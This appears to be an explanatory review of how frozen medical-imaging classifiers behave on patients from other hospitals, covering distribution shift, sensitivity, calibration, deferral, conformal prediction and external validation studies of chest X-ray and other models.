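# Frozen Medical-Imaging Classifiers on Patients from Other Hospitals, and What Their Failures Mean for Human Oversight

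## Image classifiers, patient cohorts and the measures used to judge them

A medical-imaging classifier is a program that takes an image, such as an X-ray or a photograph of a skin lesion, and returns a score for each abnormality its developers trained it to find. Developers train it on labelled images, usually from a few hospitals, then freeze it and supply it for use elsewhere. A cohort is a set of patients and their images, gathered at particular sites under particular rules. The source cohort provides the training images, and the target cohort consists of the patients on whom another hospital uses the program. The two cohorts never match exactly, because they differ in the scanners used, how common each disease is, and how people label it. Any such difference is called a distribution shift. A classifier can do well on the source cohort and badly on the target cohort, and the clinician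 who supervises it may be unable to tell.

Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained a neural network called DenseNet-121 on chest X-rays from the clinical centre of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They then ran it, unchanged, on X-rays from Stanford Hospital and two hospitals in Hanoi. Software first shrinks each X-ray to 320 by 320 grey pixels. Layers of filters turn the pixels into a 10-by-10 grid with 1,024 numbers at each position, and the network averages over the grid to get 1,024 numbers for the whole image, called its features. The features have no names, but some combination of them tends to be high when, say, there is fluid in the lungs. A last layer takes 14 weighted sums of the features, one per finding, and converts each into a score between 0 and 1. The program flags a finding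 as present when its score is above that finding's operating threshold. Chapagai and colleagues chose the thresholds on NIH images that they had kept out of training, using a criterion that trades missed findings against false alarms.

At NIH, the network flagged 42.4% of the X-rays that showed pulmonary edema, which is fluid in the lungs. At Stanford, it flagged 0.8%, or one X-ray in 121. The network could still distinguish edema fairly well at Stanford, since edema cases there tended to score higher than other cases, but the edema cases almost never scored above a threshold that suited NIH patients.

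### What "frozen" covers

In the Stanford test, the network's weights and thresholds stayed fixed. American regulators call such an algorithm "locked". The US Food and Drug Administration's 2019 discussion paper, *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*, defines a locked algorithm as one that always gives the same result for the same input and does not change with use.

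In *TRUST* (2026), a study of breast-cancer screening, researchers trained a model on one set of mammograms and applied its weights unchanged to another, but they chose a new threshold on 20% of the new cases and measured performance on the remaining 80%. This test is easier than the one at Stanford because the researchers adjusted the threshold to the new cases, which a hospital can do only if it has labelled cases of its own.

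Developers also use "frozen" to describe the encoder alone. They take a foundation encoder, a large network pretrained on a great many images, keep its weights fixed, and train only a small classifier, called a head, on the features it produces. *CANDOR* (Tayebi Arasteh, Nebelung and Truhn, 2026) describes this as common in medical imaging, where labelled cases are scarce and one encoder can be used for many findings. Once developers also fix the head and its threshold, the whole product is frozen.

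A head trained on a frozen encoder cannot recover what the encoder's output leaves out. Muthyala, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Frozen Foundation-Model Embeddings Discard Small-Lesion Signal in Chest Radiography*, inserted tiny patterns into chest X-rays and tested five encoders that divide an image into patches, compute features for each patch and then condense them into one summary. A simple classifier told altered from clean images about as well as chance when it used the summary, but almost perfectly when it used only the features of the altered patches. The same summaries supported diagnoses that depend on the whole image, such as an enlarged heart, so a developer who tests only on large and obvious findings would not discover the loss.

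### Why products stay frozen

A regulator, a hospital and an outside researcher can all test a fixed product and know that they have tested the same thing. In the European Union, an update may count as a significant change and trigger a new conformity assessment. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation and its implications* (Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues, 2026) reports that the paperwork and cost often lead manufacturers to sell a static model. The United States had cleared or authorised more than 1,500 devices with machine learning by June 2026, and marketed devices of this kind are generally locked, according to *AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026).

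Freyer and colleagues point out that a static model gradually loses accuracy as patients, clinical practice and measuring conditions change. Afdideh and colleagues note that the FDA's database of adverse events cannot capture this gradual decline because it is not a reportable event.

Under FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a manufacturer can describe in advance which changes it intends to make to a device and how it will validate them. The agency reviews the plan once, together with the device. The makers of Fibresolve, a system for diagnosing lung fibrosis, retrained it under such a plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* reports that the new version had to meet the same sensitivity and specificity targets as the original. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined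 Change Control Plans*, examined 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. They found that only 43 (5.4%) had a plan, according to Eglovitch (2026) in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*.

### The measures, on 1,000 patients

Suppose a classifier scores 1,000 patients for a disease that 100 of them have. It gives only four different scores, which keeps the arithmetic short.

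| Score | Patients | With the disease | Without it | Share with the disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 50 | 40 | 10 | 80% |
| 0.60 | 100 | 30 | 70 | 30% |
| 0.20 | 250 | 20 | 230 | 8% |
| 0.05 | 600 | 10 | 590 | 1.7% |
| All | 1,000 | 100 | 900 | 10% |

At an operating threshold of 0.50, the classifier flags the 150 patients in the top two rows. Sensitivity is the share of diseased patients it flags, 70 of 100, or 70%. Specificity is the share of healthy patients it leaves unflagged, 820 of 900, or 91%. A clinician looking at a single result needs to know how likely it is to be right, which the predictive values measure. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the disease, 70 of 150, or 47%. The negative predictive value is the share of unflagged patients who are healthy, 820 of 850, or 96%. Predictive values depend on how common the disease is. If only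 10 of the 1,000 patients had it, the same sensitivity and specificity would yield 7 true flags and 88 false ones, a positive predictive value of 7%. Low values also occur in practice. At NIH, 36% of the flags from the network of Chapagai and colleagues were right, according to the available labels.

Plain accuracy can be very misleading. The classifier in the table is right about 890 patients, but a program that flags nobody is right about 900. *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims* (2026) describes the opposite case, a public set of children's chest X-rays in which 62.5% of the test images show pneumonia, so a program that always answers "pneumonia" is 62.5% accurate. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, avoids this problem because any program that always gives the same answer scores 50%.

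The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on the threshold. Pairing each of the 100 diseased patients with each of the 900 healthy ones gives 90,000 pairs. The diseased patient has the higher score in 72,000 of them, and the scores tie in 13,000. Counting each tie as half gives 78,500 out of 90,000, an AUROC of 0.87. On this scale, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. Halving every score would leave the AUROC at 0.87, because the order would not change, but no patient would reach the threshold of 0.50 and sensitivity would be zero.

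The result for edema at Stanford was close to this, with an AUROC of 0.83. *From Classification to Localization and Clinical Validation* (Chamveha, Promwiset and colleagues, 2026) reports a milder version. Several of the researchers work for the maker of the system they tested. They trained it at one Bangkok hospital and applied it with fixed thresholds to 5,992 X-rays from 13 hospitals across Thailand. Mean AUROC fell only slightly, from 0.994 to 0.970, but mean sensitivity fell from 92% to 82%. For atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, sensitivity fell from 91% to 67% while the AUROC was still 0.983, though the 13 hospitals supplied only 118 such cases. The abstract gives the sensitivity for the Bangkok hospital but only the AUROC for the 13 hospitals.

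Calibration is how closely a classifier's scores, read as probabilities, match the observed frequency of disease. In the table, 100 patients have a score of 0.60. If the scores were well calibrated, about 60 of these patients would have the disease, but only 30 do. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between score and observed frequency, with each row weighted by its share of patients: 0.05 × 0.10 + 0.10 × 0.30 + 0.25 × 0.12 + 0.60 × 0.033 = 0.085. Real classifiers give continuous scores, so researchers first sort them into bins (15 of equal width in *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims*), and the ECE depends somewhat on how they choose the bins.

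The Brier score is the average squared difference between a patient's score and the outcome, with disease counted as 1 and health as 0. It is 0.071 here, and lower is better. A program that gave every patient a score of 0.10 would have a Brier score of 0.090. Its ECE would be zero even though it could not distinguish between patients, so ECE is not enough on its own.

### Internal, external and local testing

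Internal testing uses patients from the source cohort whom the developers kept out of training. Chapagai and colleagues split the NIH data by patient, so no patient's X-rays appeared in both the training and test sets. External testing uses patients from other hospitals. Local testing uses patients from the hospital that plans to use the classifier, which has its own scanners and mix of diseases.

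A classifier that does well at one outside hospital still needs local testing at the next. Averaged over the findings each site shared with NIH, the AUROC of the NIH-trained network fell from 0.857 to 0.824 at Stanford and rose from 0.829 to 0.893 in Hanoi. A third hospital could not have predicted from these results whether its own AUROC would rise or fall. Part of the rise in Hanoi probably comes from the labels. Five radiologists had agreed on the Hanoi labels, whereas software extracted the NIH labels from written reports, and scoring a classifier against noisy labels counts some correct answers as errors.

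Local testing takes expert time, and rare findings make it slow. The Stanford set of 720 X-rays contained 16 with pneumothorax (air around the lung) and 10 with a lung lesion, too few to estimate sensitivity precisely. Chapagai and colleagues still recommend re-tuning thresholds on a local sample before use, and the edema result supports this advice. The cases used to set a new threshold should not also be used to test it, which is why *TRUST* kept its 20% and 80% separate.

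### Answering some cases and passing on the rest

In selective prediction, the classifier answers only when a confidence score passes a limit, and abstains otherwise. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) traces the idea to work by Chow in 1970. *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026) divides such a system into the classifier, the confidence score and the rule that applies the limit. The standard confidence score, used for example in *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026), is the probability of the more likely answer. A patient in the table with a score of 0.60 gets "disease" with confidence 0.60, and one with a score of 0.05 gets "no disease" with confidence 0.95.

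Deferral means passing a case to a clinician when the classifier abstains. With a confidence limit of 0.70, the classifier in the table defers the 100 patients with a score of 0.60 and classifies everyone else.

Coverage is the share of cases the classifier answers itself, here 900 of 1,000, or 90%. *Answer or Defer?* (2026), a study of brain scans, cautions that coverage measures how much of a task a program could take over, not how much work a clinic would save. Coverage can also change while the limit stays the same. A limit that developers set to defer a tenth of their own patients may defer far more or far fewer elsewhere. *Does Image Disagreement Help Decide Which Breast Ultrasound Predictions to Defer?* (2026) explains that the actual coverage depends on how the scores are distributed in the new group.

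Selective error, often called selective risk, is the error rate among the cases the classifier answers itself. Without deferral, the classifier in the table makes 110 errors in 1,000 cases. With the limit at 0.70, it defers 100 patients and makes 40 errors in the other 900 (4.4%). With the limit at 0.85, it defers 350 and makes 20 errors in the other 650 (3.1%). Plotting these pairs for every limit gives the risk-coverage curve, and researchers often report the area under it (AURC), where lower is better. Selective error can fall even when deferral catches no missed disease. At 0.70, all the errors among the deferred patients are false alarms. The 30 diseased patients whom the classifier misses all have higher confidence scores, so none of them are sent to a clinician, even though the error rate falls by more than half.

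Those 30 and the 10 false alarms in the top row are silent failures, because the prediction is wrong, the confidence is high and nothing prompts a person to look again. Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger (2023) point out in *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification* that good calibration does not prevent this. If the bottom row were perfectly calibrated, 30 of its 600 patients would have the disease, and the classifier would clear each of those 30 with 95% confidence. Catching such failures depends on whether wrong answers get lower confidence than right ones. Researchers measure this with a second AUROC, computed over correct and incorrect answers instead of diseased and healthy patients. For flagged findings, Chapagai and colleagues report values of 0.61 to 0.69 across their hospitals, which is better than chance but modest.

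### Doubtful cases and unfamiliar images

An out-of-distribution detector tests whether an image resembles the training images, which is a different task from abstaining on doubtful cases. If a network was trained on adults, the detector should flag a child's X-ray even when the network diagnoses it correctly. It should not flag an ordinary adult X-ray just because a faint shadow on it is hard to read.

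Some errors pass both checks. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues show an X-ray of a patient with pneumothorax. Among X-rays taken from the same angle, its five nearest neighbours in an encoder's feature space all come from patients without the condition. Such an image is not unusual, but a classifier can still give a confident wrong answer for it. Across 11 encoders, heads missed 30% of the diseased images that lay closer to images without the finding than to others with it, compared with 17% of the remaining diseased images.

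This matters for human oversight because clinicians can correct only the errors they see and recognise. When a classifier defers a case, the clinician knows that the prediction is uncertain. At Stanford, however, the classifier failed to flag edema in 120 of the 121 X-rays that showed it, so a clinician who relied on the flags would have seen no error to correct in those 120.

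## What theory says about a fixed decision rule on changed data

A frozen classifier applies the same rule at every hospital, but its error rate also depends on the patients. This is how one network could flag 42% of edema cases at NIH and under 1% at Stanford.

Statisticians describe a hospital's patients by a joint distribution, P(X, Y), which gives the probability of every combination of an image X and a label Y, either "disease" or "no disease". The classifier's error rate is the total probability of the combinations it gets wrong, so it can change whenever P(X, Y) changes.

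The joint distribution of images (X) and disease status (Y) factors in two ways. P(Y) × P(X|Y) multiplies how common the disease is by the distribution of images among patients with and without it. P(X) × P(Y|X) multiplies how common each image is by the probability of disease given that image. A classifier's score estimates P(Y|X) in the source cohort. Whether that estimate still holds in the target cohort depends on which factors have changed.

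### Five kinds of shift

Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, sort shifts by cause and effect. They first ask whether the disease causes the image or the image causes the label. They test this by imagining that someone had edited the image before it was labelled. The edit would change a radiologist's reading, so the image causes that label, but it would not change a biopsy result, so with biopsy labels the disease causes the image. Labels from radiology reports, like those at NIH, are harder to place, because the radiologist may also have relied on blood tests.

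Castro and colleagues also separate the image from the patient's real anatomy, Z, which the image records imperfectly. They end up with five kinds of shift.

| Shift | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Acquisition | How anatomy becomes an image, P(X given Z) | Developers train on 3-tesla MRI scans and the hospital has a 1.5-tesla scanner |
| Prevalence | How common the disease is, P(Y) | Pneumonia is more common in January than in August |
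| Manifestation | How the disease shows in the body, P(Z given Y) | Tuberculosis forms fewer lung cavities in patients with advanced HIV |
| Annotation | How people label the same image, P(Y given X) | One clinic counts mild diabetic eye damage as disease and another does not |
| Population | Who the patients are, P(Z) | The hospital's patients are older than the training cohort |

Prevalence shift is the easiest to correct. Castro and colleagues see no clear solution to annotation shift short of relabelling, and they say that correcting manifestation shift requires strong assumptions about how the disease's appearance has changed. Engineers can reduce acquisition shift by standardising the images or by training a network to use features that do not depend on the scanner, but such methods can backfire if prevalence has also changed. Population shift is harmless in principle when the label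 depends only on the image and the training cohort covered the full range of patients.

A move between hospitals usually combines several shifts. Castro and colleagues imagine a prostate cancer model whose developers used a high-resolution scanner and mostly younger patients, while the hospital has an ordinary scanner and older patients. They warn that when scanner and age vary together, a model may learn to predict cancer from image quality. Image quality is then a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the source cohort without being evidence of the disease. Patient selection can also distort a dataset. Doctors biopsy a mole only if it looks suspicious, so a dataset with biopsy labels leaves out most ordinary moles.

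### When the disease becomes rarer

Suppose a classifier has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. At a hospital where 30% of patients have the disease, it correctly flags 270 of the 300 diseased patients in every 1,000 and wrongly flags 70 of the 700 healthy ones, so its positive predictive value is 270/340, or 79%. At a hospital where 3% have the disease, it correctly flags 27 patients in every 1,000 and wrongly flags 97, so its positive predictive value is 22%. A clinician who learned at the first hospital that about four in five flags are right would trust far too many at the second, although sensitivity, specificity and AUROC are the same at both.

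The scores themselves also need correcting. By Bayes' rule, the odds of disease given an image equal the odds of disease before anyone sees the image, times a likelihood ratio, which is how much more often that image occurs in diseased patients than in healthy ones. If the likelihood ratio is the same at both hospitals, only the prior odds need replacing:

target odds = source odds × [target prevalence ÷ (1 − target prevalence)] ÷ [source prevalence ÷ (1 − source prevalence)]

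A score of 0.50 means odds of 1. Moving from 30% to 3% prevalence multiplies the odds by 0.0309 ÷ 0.4286 = 0.072. A patient scored at 0.50 therefore has odds of disease of 0.072 at the second hospital, which is a probability of about 6.7%. *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, by Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, gives the same correction for any number of classes.

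The formula assumes that P(X|Y) is unchanged, meaning that diseased patients' images look the same at both hospitals, and so do healthy patients' images. It also needs scores that were accurate probabilities in the source cohort, which neural networks often don't produce. Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023), in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, therefore combined recalibration with a correction for prevalence. They tested it on 30 medical image tasks, resampling the test images until one class was up to ten times as common as another. Calibration error grew with the change in prevalence for uncorrected networks but stayed close to zero with the combined method, which needs only an estimate of the new prevalence. Because they created the shift by resampling, P(X|Y) stayed the same, which can't be assumed at a hospital with a different scanner.

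A hospital may not know its own prevalence. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, show how to recover it from unlabelled images ("label shift" is the machine-learning name for prevalence shift). The share of patients whom the classifier flags is

flag rate = sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence).

If the classifier with 90% sensitivity and specificity flags 12.4% of patients at a new hospital, solving the equation gives a prevalence of 3%. The calculation uses the sensitivity and specificity measured in the source cohort, so it also assumes that P(X|Y) has not changed.

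### When a scanner lowers every score

Now suppose that prevalence stays the same but the scanner changes. On the old scanner, healthy patients' scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, written N(0,1), and diseased patients' scores follow N(2,1). The threshold is 1. The new scanner lowers every score by 1.5. The results for 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have the disease, are as follows.

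| | Old scanner | New scanner |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 92% | 92% |
| Sensitivity | 84% | 31% |
| Specificity | 84% | 99% |
| Missed patients | 16 | 69 |
| False alarms | 143 | 6 |
| Accuracy | 84% | 93% |

The AUROC stays the same because the patients' ranking by score does not change. Accuracy rises because most patients are healthy and the classifier now leaves nearly all of them unflagged. The share of flags that are correct also rises, from 37% to about 85%. A clinician who checks only the flagged cases would conclude that the classifier had improved, while the number of missed patients has more than quadrupled. Lowering the threshold to −0.5 would fully restore the original performance, but doing so requires knowing that the scores have shifted.

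Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, point out that a scanner change can alter a classifier's outputs in much the same way as a change in prevalence, and that the wrong correction can do serious harm. Suppose the new scanner lowers scores by only 0.5 and prevalence stays at 30%. Sensitivity falls from 84% to 69%, and the flag rate falls from 36% to 25%. A hospital that attributed the lower flag rate to a change in prevalence would put it into the equation above and conclude that only 14% of its patients have the disease. The original threshold of 1 corresponded to a 30% probability of disease. To keep flagging patients at that probability, the hospital would raise the threshold to 1.48, which would reduce sensitivity further, to 51%.

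The method of Roschewitz and colleagues is meant to distinguish the two causes. It estimates the new prevalence, resamples the source images to match it, and tests whether the resampled images still differ from the new ones. If they do, something other than prevalence has changed. With 250 mammography exams, a test on the classifier's outputs detected 25% of scanner changes, whereas tests on image features from trained networks detected at least 80%. No test of this type can detect pure annotation shift, because only the labels change and the images stay the same.

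### Chow's rule for deferring

Chow's rule determines when a classifier should defer by comparing expected losses. Let a wrong answer have a loss of 1, a right answer 0, and a deferral c, where c is between 0 and 1. An answer with probability p of being right has an expected loss of 1 − p, so the classifier's best answer is the most probable class. Deferring has a lower expected loss than that answer when c is less than 1 minus the highest class probability, so the classifier should defer when its highest class probability is below 1 − c.

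With c = 0.2, the rule defers patients whose probability of disease is between 0.2 and 0.8. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) notes that the exact probability doesn't matter outside this range, since 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision.

In medicine, a missed disease usually does more harm than a false alarm. In *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts*, Liang, Peng and Sun (2024) give a general form of the rule, in which the classifier defers if every answer has a higher expected loss than deferring. If the loss is 10 for a missed disease, 1 for a false alarm and 0.2 for a deferral, the classifier should answer "no disease" only when the probability of disease is below 2%, and "disease" only when it is above 80%.

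Chow's rule is optimal only with the true P(Y|X) for the patients being classified. If the simple version with c = 0.2 is moved from the hospital with 30% prevalence to the one with 3%, the frozen rule still defers patients with scores from 0.20 to 0.80. After prior correction, however, the patients whose true probability lies between 0.2 and 0.8 have scores from 0.78 to 0.98. The frozen rule would therefore send clinicians many patients who are almost certainly healthy, and it would call a patient with a score of 0.90 diseased, although the true probability of disease is 39%.

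### A threshold with a guaranteed error rate

*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) gives a procedure that does not need true probabilities. It takes any classifier and any confidence score, a target selective error such as 5%, and a small probability δ with which the guarantee may fail. It also needs a calibration sample of labelled cases held out from training.

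The procedure ranks the calibration cases by confidence and tries a confidence limit. It counts the errors among the cases above the limit and computes an upper bound, the true error rate at which so few errors would occur with a probability of only δ. It lowers the limit if the bound is below the target, so that the classifier answers more cases, and raises it if the bound is above the target. To allow for repeated tries, it divides δ by the number of steps in the search. With ordinary photographs in 1,000 categories, Geifman and El-Yaniv could guarantee, with 99.9% probability, that the right category was among the classifier's top five for at least 98% of the images it answered, which were almost 60% of the total.

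The bound depends heavily on the number of labelled cases. If the true error rate were 5%, the chance of 59 correct answers in a row would be 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. So at least 59 faultless answers are needed to establish an error rate of at most 5% with 95% confidence, even with only one try. *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) used a similar method on small photographs, also with a 5% target. With 1,000 calibration images and the best of five confidence scores, the classifier answered 85% of the test images, and 2% of those answers were wrong. With 250 calibration images, two of the five scores could not meet the target at any limit.

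All of this assumes that the calibration cases and the future cases are independent draws from the same distribution. Suppose a chest X-ray classifier, among the cases it answers, is wrong on 1% of X-rays of standing patients and 10% of X-rays taken at the bedside. If 80% of the answered cases at the source hospital are X-rays of standing patients, the selective error there is 2.8%, which is below 5%. At a hospital where 80% of the answered cases are bedside X-rays, it is 8.2%, even though the calculation was correct for the source hospital's mix of patients.

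### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction returns a set of possible labels instead of abstaining. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes the usual version. Each calibration case gets a score of 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the true label, so a high score means a bad prediction. With 99 calibration cases and a 90% guarantee, the threshold q is the 90th smallest score. For a new patient, the set contains every label to which the classifier gives a probability of at least 1 − q. When the set contains both "disease" and "no disease", a hospital can defer the case.

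The proof ranks the new patient's value together with the 99 calibration values. If all 100 cases are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely, the new value has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case the set includes the true label. This holds even for a very bad classifier, though its sets would be large and useless. Cases are always exchangeable when they are drawn independently from one distribution, but generally not when the calibration cases come from one hospital and the new patient from another.

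*Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) shows that, if the cases are independent, the chance that a set includes the true label falls by at most 2d − d². Here d is the total variation distance between source and target, which is the largest difference in any one event's probability under the two distributions. With d = 0.05, a 90% guarantee becomes about 80%. A hospital would need to know d to use this bound, and d depends on the labels as well as the images.

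The guarantee is also an average over patients. If 10% of patients have the disease, a method could meet a 90% guarantee while leaving "disease" out of the set for all of them. In *Mitigating Class-Tail Undercoverage in Medical Vision-Language Models under Clinical Shift*, Akhtar and Tanveer (2026) found a milder case of this when they calibrated a conformal method for a frozen skin-image model on one dataset and applied it to another. Among the cases that the system did not defer, the sets contained the true diagnosis 96.4% of the time overall, but only 77.0% of the time for actinic keratosis, a precancerous lesion. Setting a separate limit for vulnerable diagnoses raised the actinic keratosis figure to 97.0%. Akhtar and Tanveer state that their guarantee holds only for exchangeable cases, so it does not cover the improvement they measured on outside data.

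### Why unlabelled images cannot reveal the error rate

A hospital cannot, in general, estimate a classifier's error rate from unlabelled images alone, however many it has. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that someone who knows the source cohort completely, and the distribution of the target images, can work out an arbitrary classifier's error rate only if the available assumptions determine P(Y|X) in the target cohort.

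Suppose, for example, that every X-ray either has a shadow or is clear, and that the classifier flags the shadows. At the source hospital, 30% of patients have the disease. A shadow appears in 90% of the diseased patients and 10% of the healthy ones, so the disease is present in 79% of patients with a shadow and 4.5% of patients without one. At the target hospital, 124 of 1,000 X-rays have a shadow, and two explanations fit that number.

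| Per 1,000 target patients | The disease is rarer but looks the same | Shadows are rarer but mean the same |
|---|---|---|
| X-rays with a shadow | 124 | 124 |
| Flagged patients with the disease | 27 | 98 |
| False alarms | 97 | 26 |
| Missed patients | 3 | 40 |
| Total errors | 100 | 66 |

In the middle column, P(X|Y) is unchanged and prevalence has fallen to 3%. In the right-hand column, P(Y|X) is unchanged, an assumption known as covariate shift, and prevalence is about 14%. The images are identical in both cases, and so are the scores, flags and deferrals, because the classifier computes them all from the images. Analyzing the images therefore cannot show whether the classifier is missing 3 patients or 40. Without any such assumption, the classifier could be doing even worse, because all 124 patients with shadows could be healthy and all the others diseased with no change in the images.

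### Assumptions that make an estimate possible

Under covariate shift, a hospital can reuse the labelled source cases by weighting each one. The weight is the share of that kind of image in the target cohort divided by its share in the source cohort. In the bedside example, standing patients get a weight of 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25 and bedside patients get a weight of 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4, which gives the correct selective error of 8.2%. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) uses the same weights to restore the conformal guarantee.

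Reweighting works only if every kind of target image also occurs in the source cohort. It also requires estimating the weights, which is hard for whole images, and large weights reduce the effective sample size. Pournaderi (2026), in *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift*, gives an example in which one group is about 21 times as common among the new cases. Any bound that scales with the largest weight is then as loose as if the calibration sample were 21 times smaller. Under prevalence shift, the weights are simpler because each class's weight is just the ratio of its new frequency to its old one.

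Other methods assume that confidence is related to correctness in the same way at both hospitals. Garg and colleagues choose a confidence threshold so that the share of source cases below it equals the source error rate. They then estimate the target error rate as the share of target cases below the same threshold. In their tests, mostly on photographs, this method was two to four times as accurate as earlier ones.

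The scanner example shows how such an estimate can fail. Suppose half the patients are diseased and the method measures confidence by a score's distance from the threshold. The error rate with the old scanner is 16%. The new scanner lowers the scores by 1.5, which leaves fewer of them close to the threshold, so the method estimates an error rate of 12% when the true rate is 35%.

Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, adjust confidence separately for each class, which lets them estimate sensitivity as well as accuracy. They report that this reduced the estimation error by 43% on real-world classification tasks. But they make the adjustment on source cases, so their estimates can also be wrong when a scanner pushes diseased patients' scores well below the threshold. *Label-Free Foundational Model Selection for Medical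 Image Classification under Distribution Shift* (2026) takes on the easier task of ranking six chest X-ray models by their likely performance at a new hospital. The rankings came close to the true order, with a rank correlation of up to 0.94, but a hospital that picks the best model this way still does not know how often that model is wrong.

A hospital that labels a random sample of its own cases needs no assumption about how the two hospitals differ. Geifman and El-Yaniv's bound then applies directly, as long as later patients resemble the sample. The sample has to include cases that the classifier answered with high confidence. If clinicians label only the cases it defers, their labels do not directly measure the selective error, because every silent failure is among the cases they did not review.

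## Tests of frozen classifiers on images from other hospitals

For *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues collected 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems (NIH, Mount Sinai in New York and a network in Indiana) and trained neural networks to detect pneumonia. They knew of no earlier external test of a neural network in radiology.

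A network trained on NIH X-rays to detect pneumonia had an AUROC of 0.750 on new NIH patients, 0.695 at Mount Sinai and 0.725 in Indiana. One trained on Mount Sinai X-rays had an AUROC of 0.802 on new patients there, 0.717 at NIH and 0.756 in Indiana. Each network did worse at the other's hospital, by too much to be due to chance. Only 39 of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia, so those results are too imprecise to show whether the networks also did worse there.

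### Networks that recognise the hospital

Training on both hospitals at once appeared to help only when the test set mixed their patients. The network's AUROC was 0.931 on new patients from NIH and Mount Sinai together, but 0.733 on the NIH patients alone and 0.805 on the Mount Sinai patients alone.

The mixed figure is higher because 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays had a pneumonia label, against about 1% at NIH. In roughly three-quarters of the pairs used to calculate the mixed AUROC, the diseased patient came from Mount Sinai and the healthy one from NIH. A program that scored patients only by hospital, with Mount Sinai higher, would rank all of those pairs correctly. Zech and colleagues found that such a program reaches an AUROC of 0.861.

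A network can exploit this only if it can identify which hospital took an X-ray. Zech and colleagues trained another network to do this, and it was right for 99.95% of NIH X-rays and 99.98% of Mount Sinai X-rays. One clue was the metal marker that technicians place in the corner of the image to show left and right, but the marker wasn't necessary. An average of 36 of the 49 regions in an NIH image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

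Another network correctly identified whether each of 6,254 Mount Sinai X-rays came from an inpatient ward or the emergency department. The two departments used machines from different makers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41%) than in the emergency department (33%). A network trained at a single hospital could therefore learn to use the department as a shortcut for predicting pneumonia.

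To test whether networks use the hospital as a cue, Zech and colleagues assembled five training cohorts that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals. Each cohort had 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUROC, new patients from both hospitals | AUROC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
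| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When pneumonia was equally common at the network's own hospitals, the network did about as well in Indiana as on those hospitals' patients. As the hospital became a stronger predictor of pneumonia, the network did better on its own hospitals' patients and worse in Indiana. The improvement is solid evidence of a shortcut, since nothing else in the design changed. The decline in Indiana is less certain, because each Indiana figure has a margin of error of about ±0.09.

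A classifier trained on features from a frozen, pretrained encoder can still learn shortcuts. Huang, McKay and Durr (2026), in *DDxBasis*, drew a green dot on 90% of the melanomas and 5% of the other lesions in a set of skin images, and trained a classifier on a frozen encoder's features. When they moved the dot to the other diagnoses in the test images, balanced accuracy fell by 25.1 points. A classifier trained without dots scored about the same on both versions of the test images. When the link was weaker, with dots on 80% of melanomas and 10% of other lesions, the drop was 11.5 points.

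Huang and colleagues also found a shortcut that nobody had planted, the direction in which the X-ray was taken. Patients too ill to stand are usually X-rayed at the bedside, from front to back, while standing patients are X-rayed from back to front. On the NIH images, the classifier's AUROC was 0.88 where the direction fitted the usual pattern for the diagnosis and 0.66 where it did not. Some of this gap may be due to differences between the patients, since disease may be more advanced, and so easier to see, in those who cannot stand.

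### How often accuracy falls

Yu, Mohajer and Eng (2022), in *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis*, reviewed 86 algorithms tested on outside data. Seventy did worse on outside data than on data from their own source, and 21 did substantially worse, losing at least 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. Yu and colleagues advise caution when an algorithm does better on outside data, since training images may have leaked into the test set or the outside patients may be unrepresentative. Another review, *Radiology artificial intelligence* (2022), compares internal and external results for 77 studies. The average loss was 6%, and results ranged from a gain of 4% to a loss of 44%.

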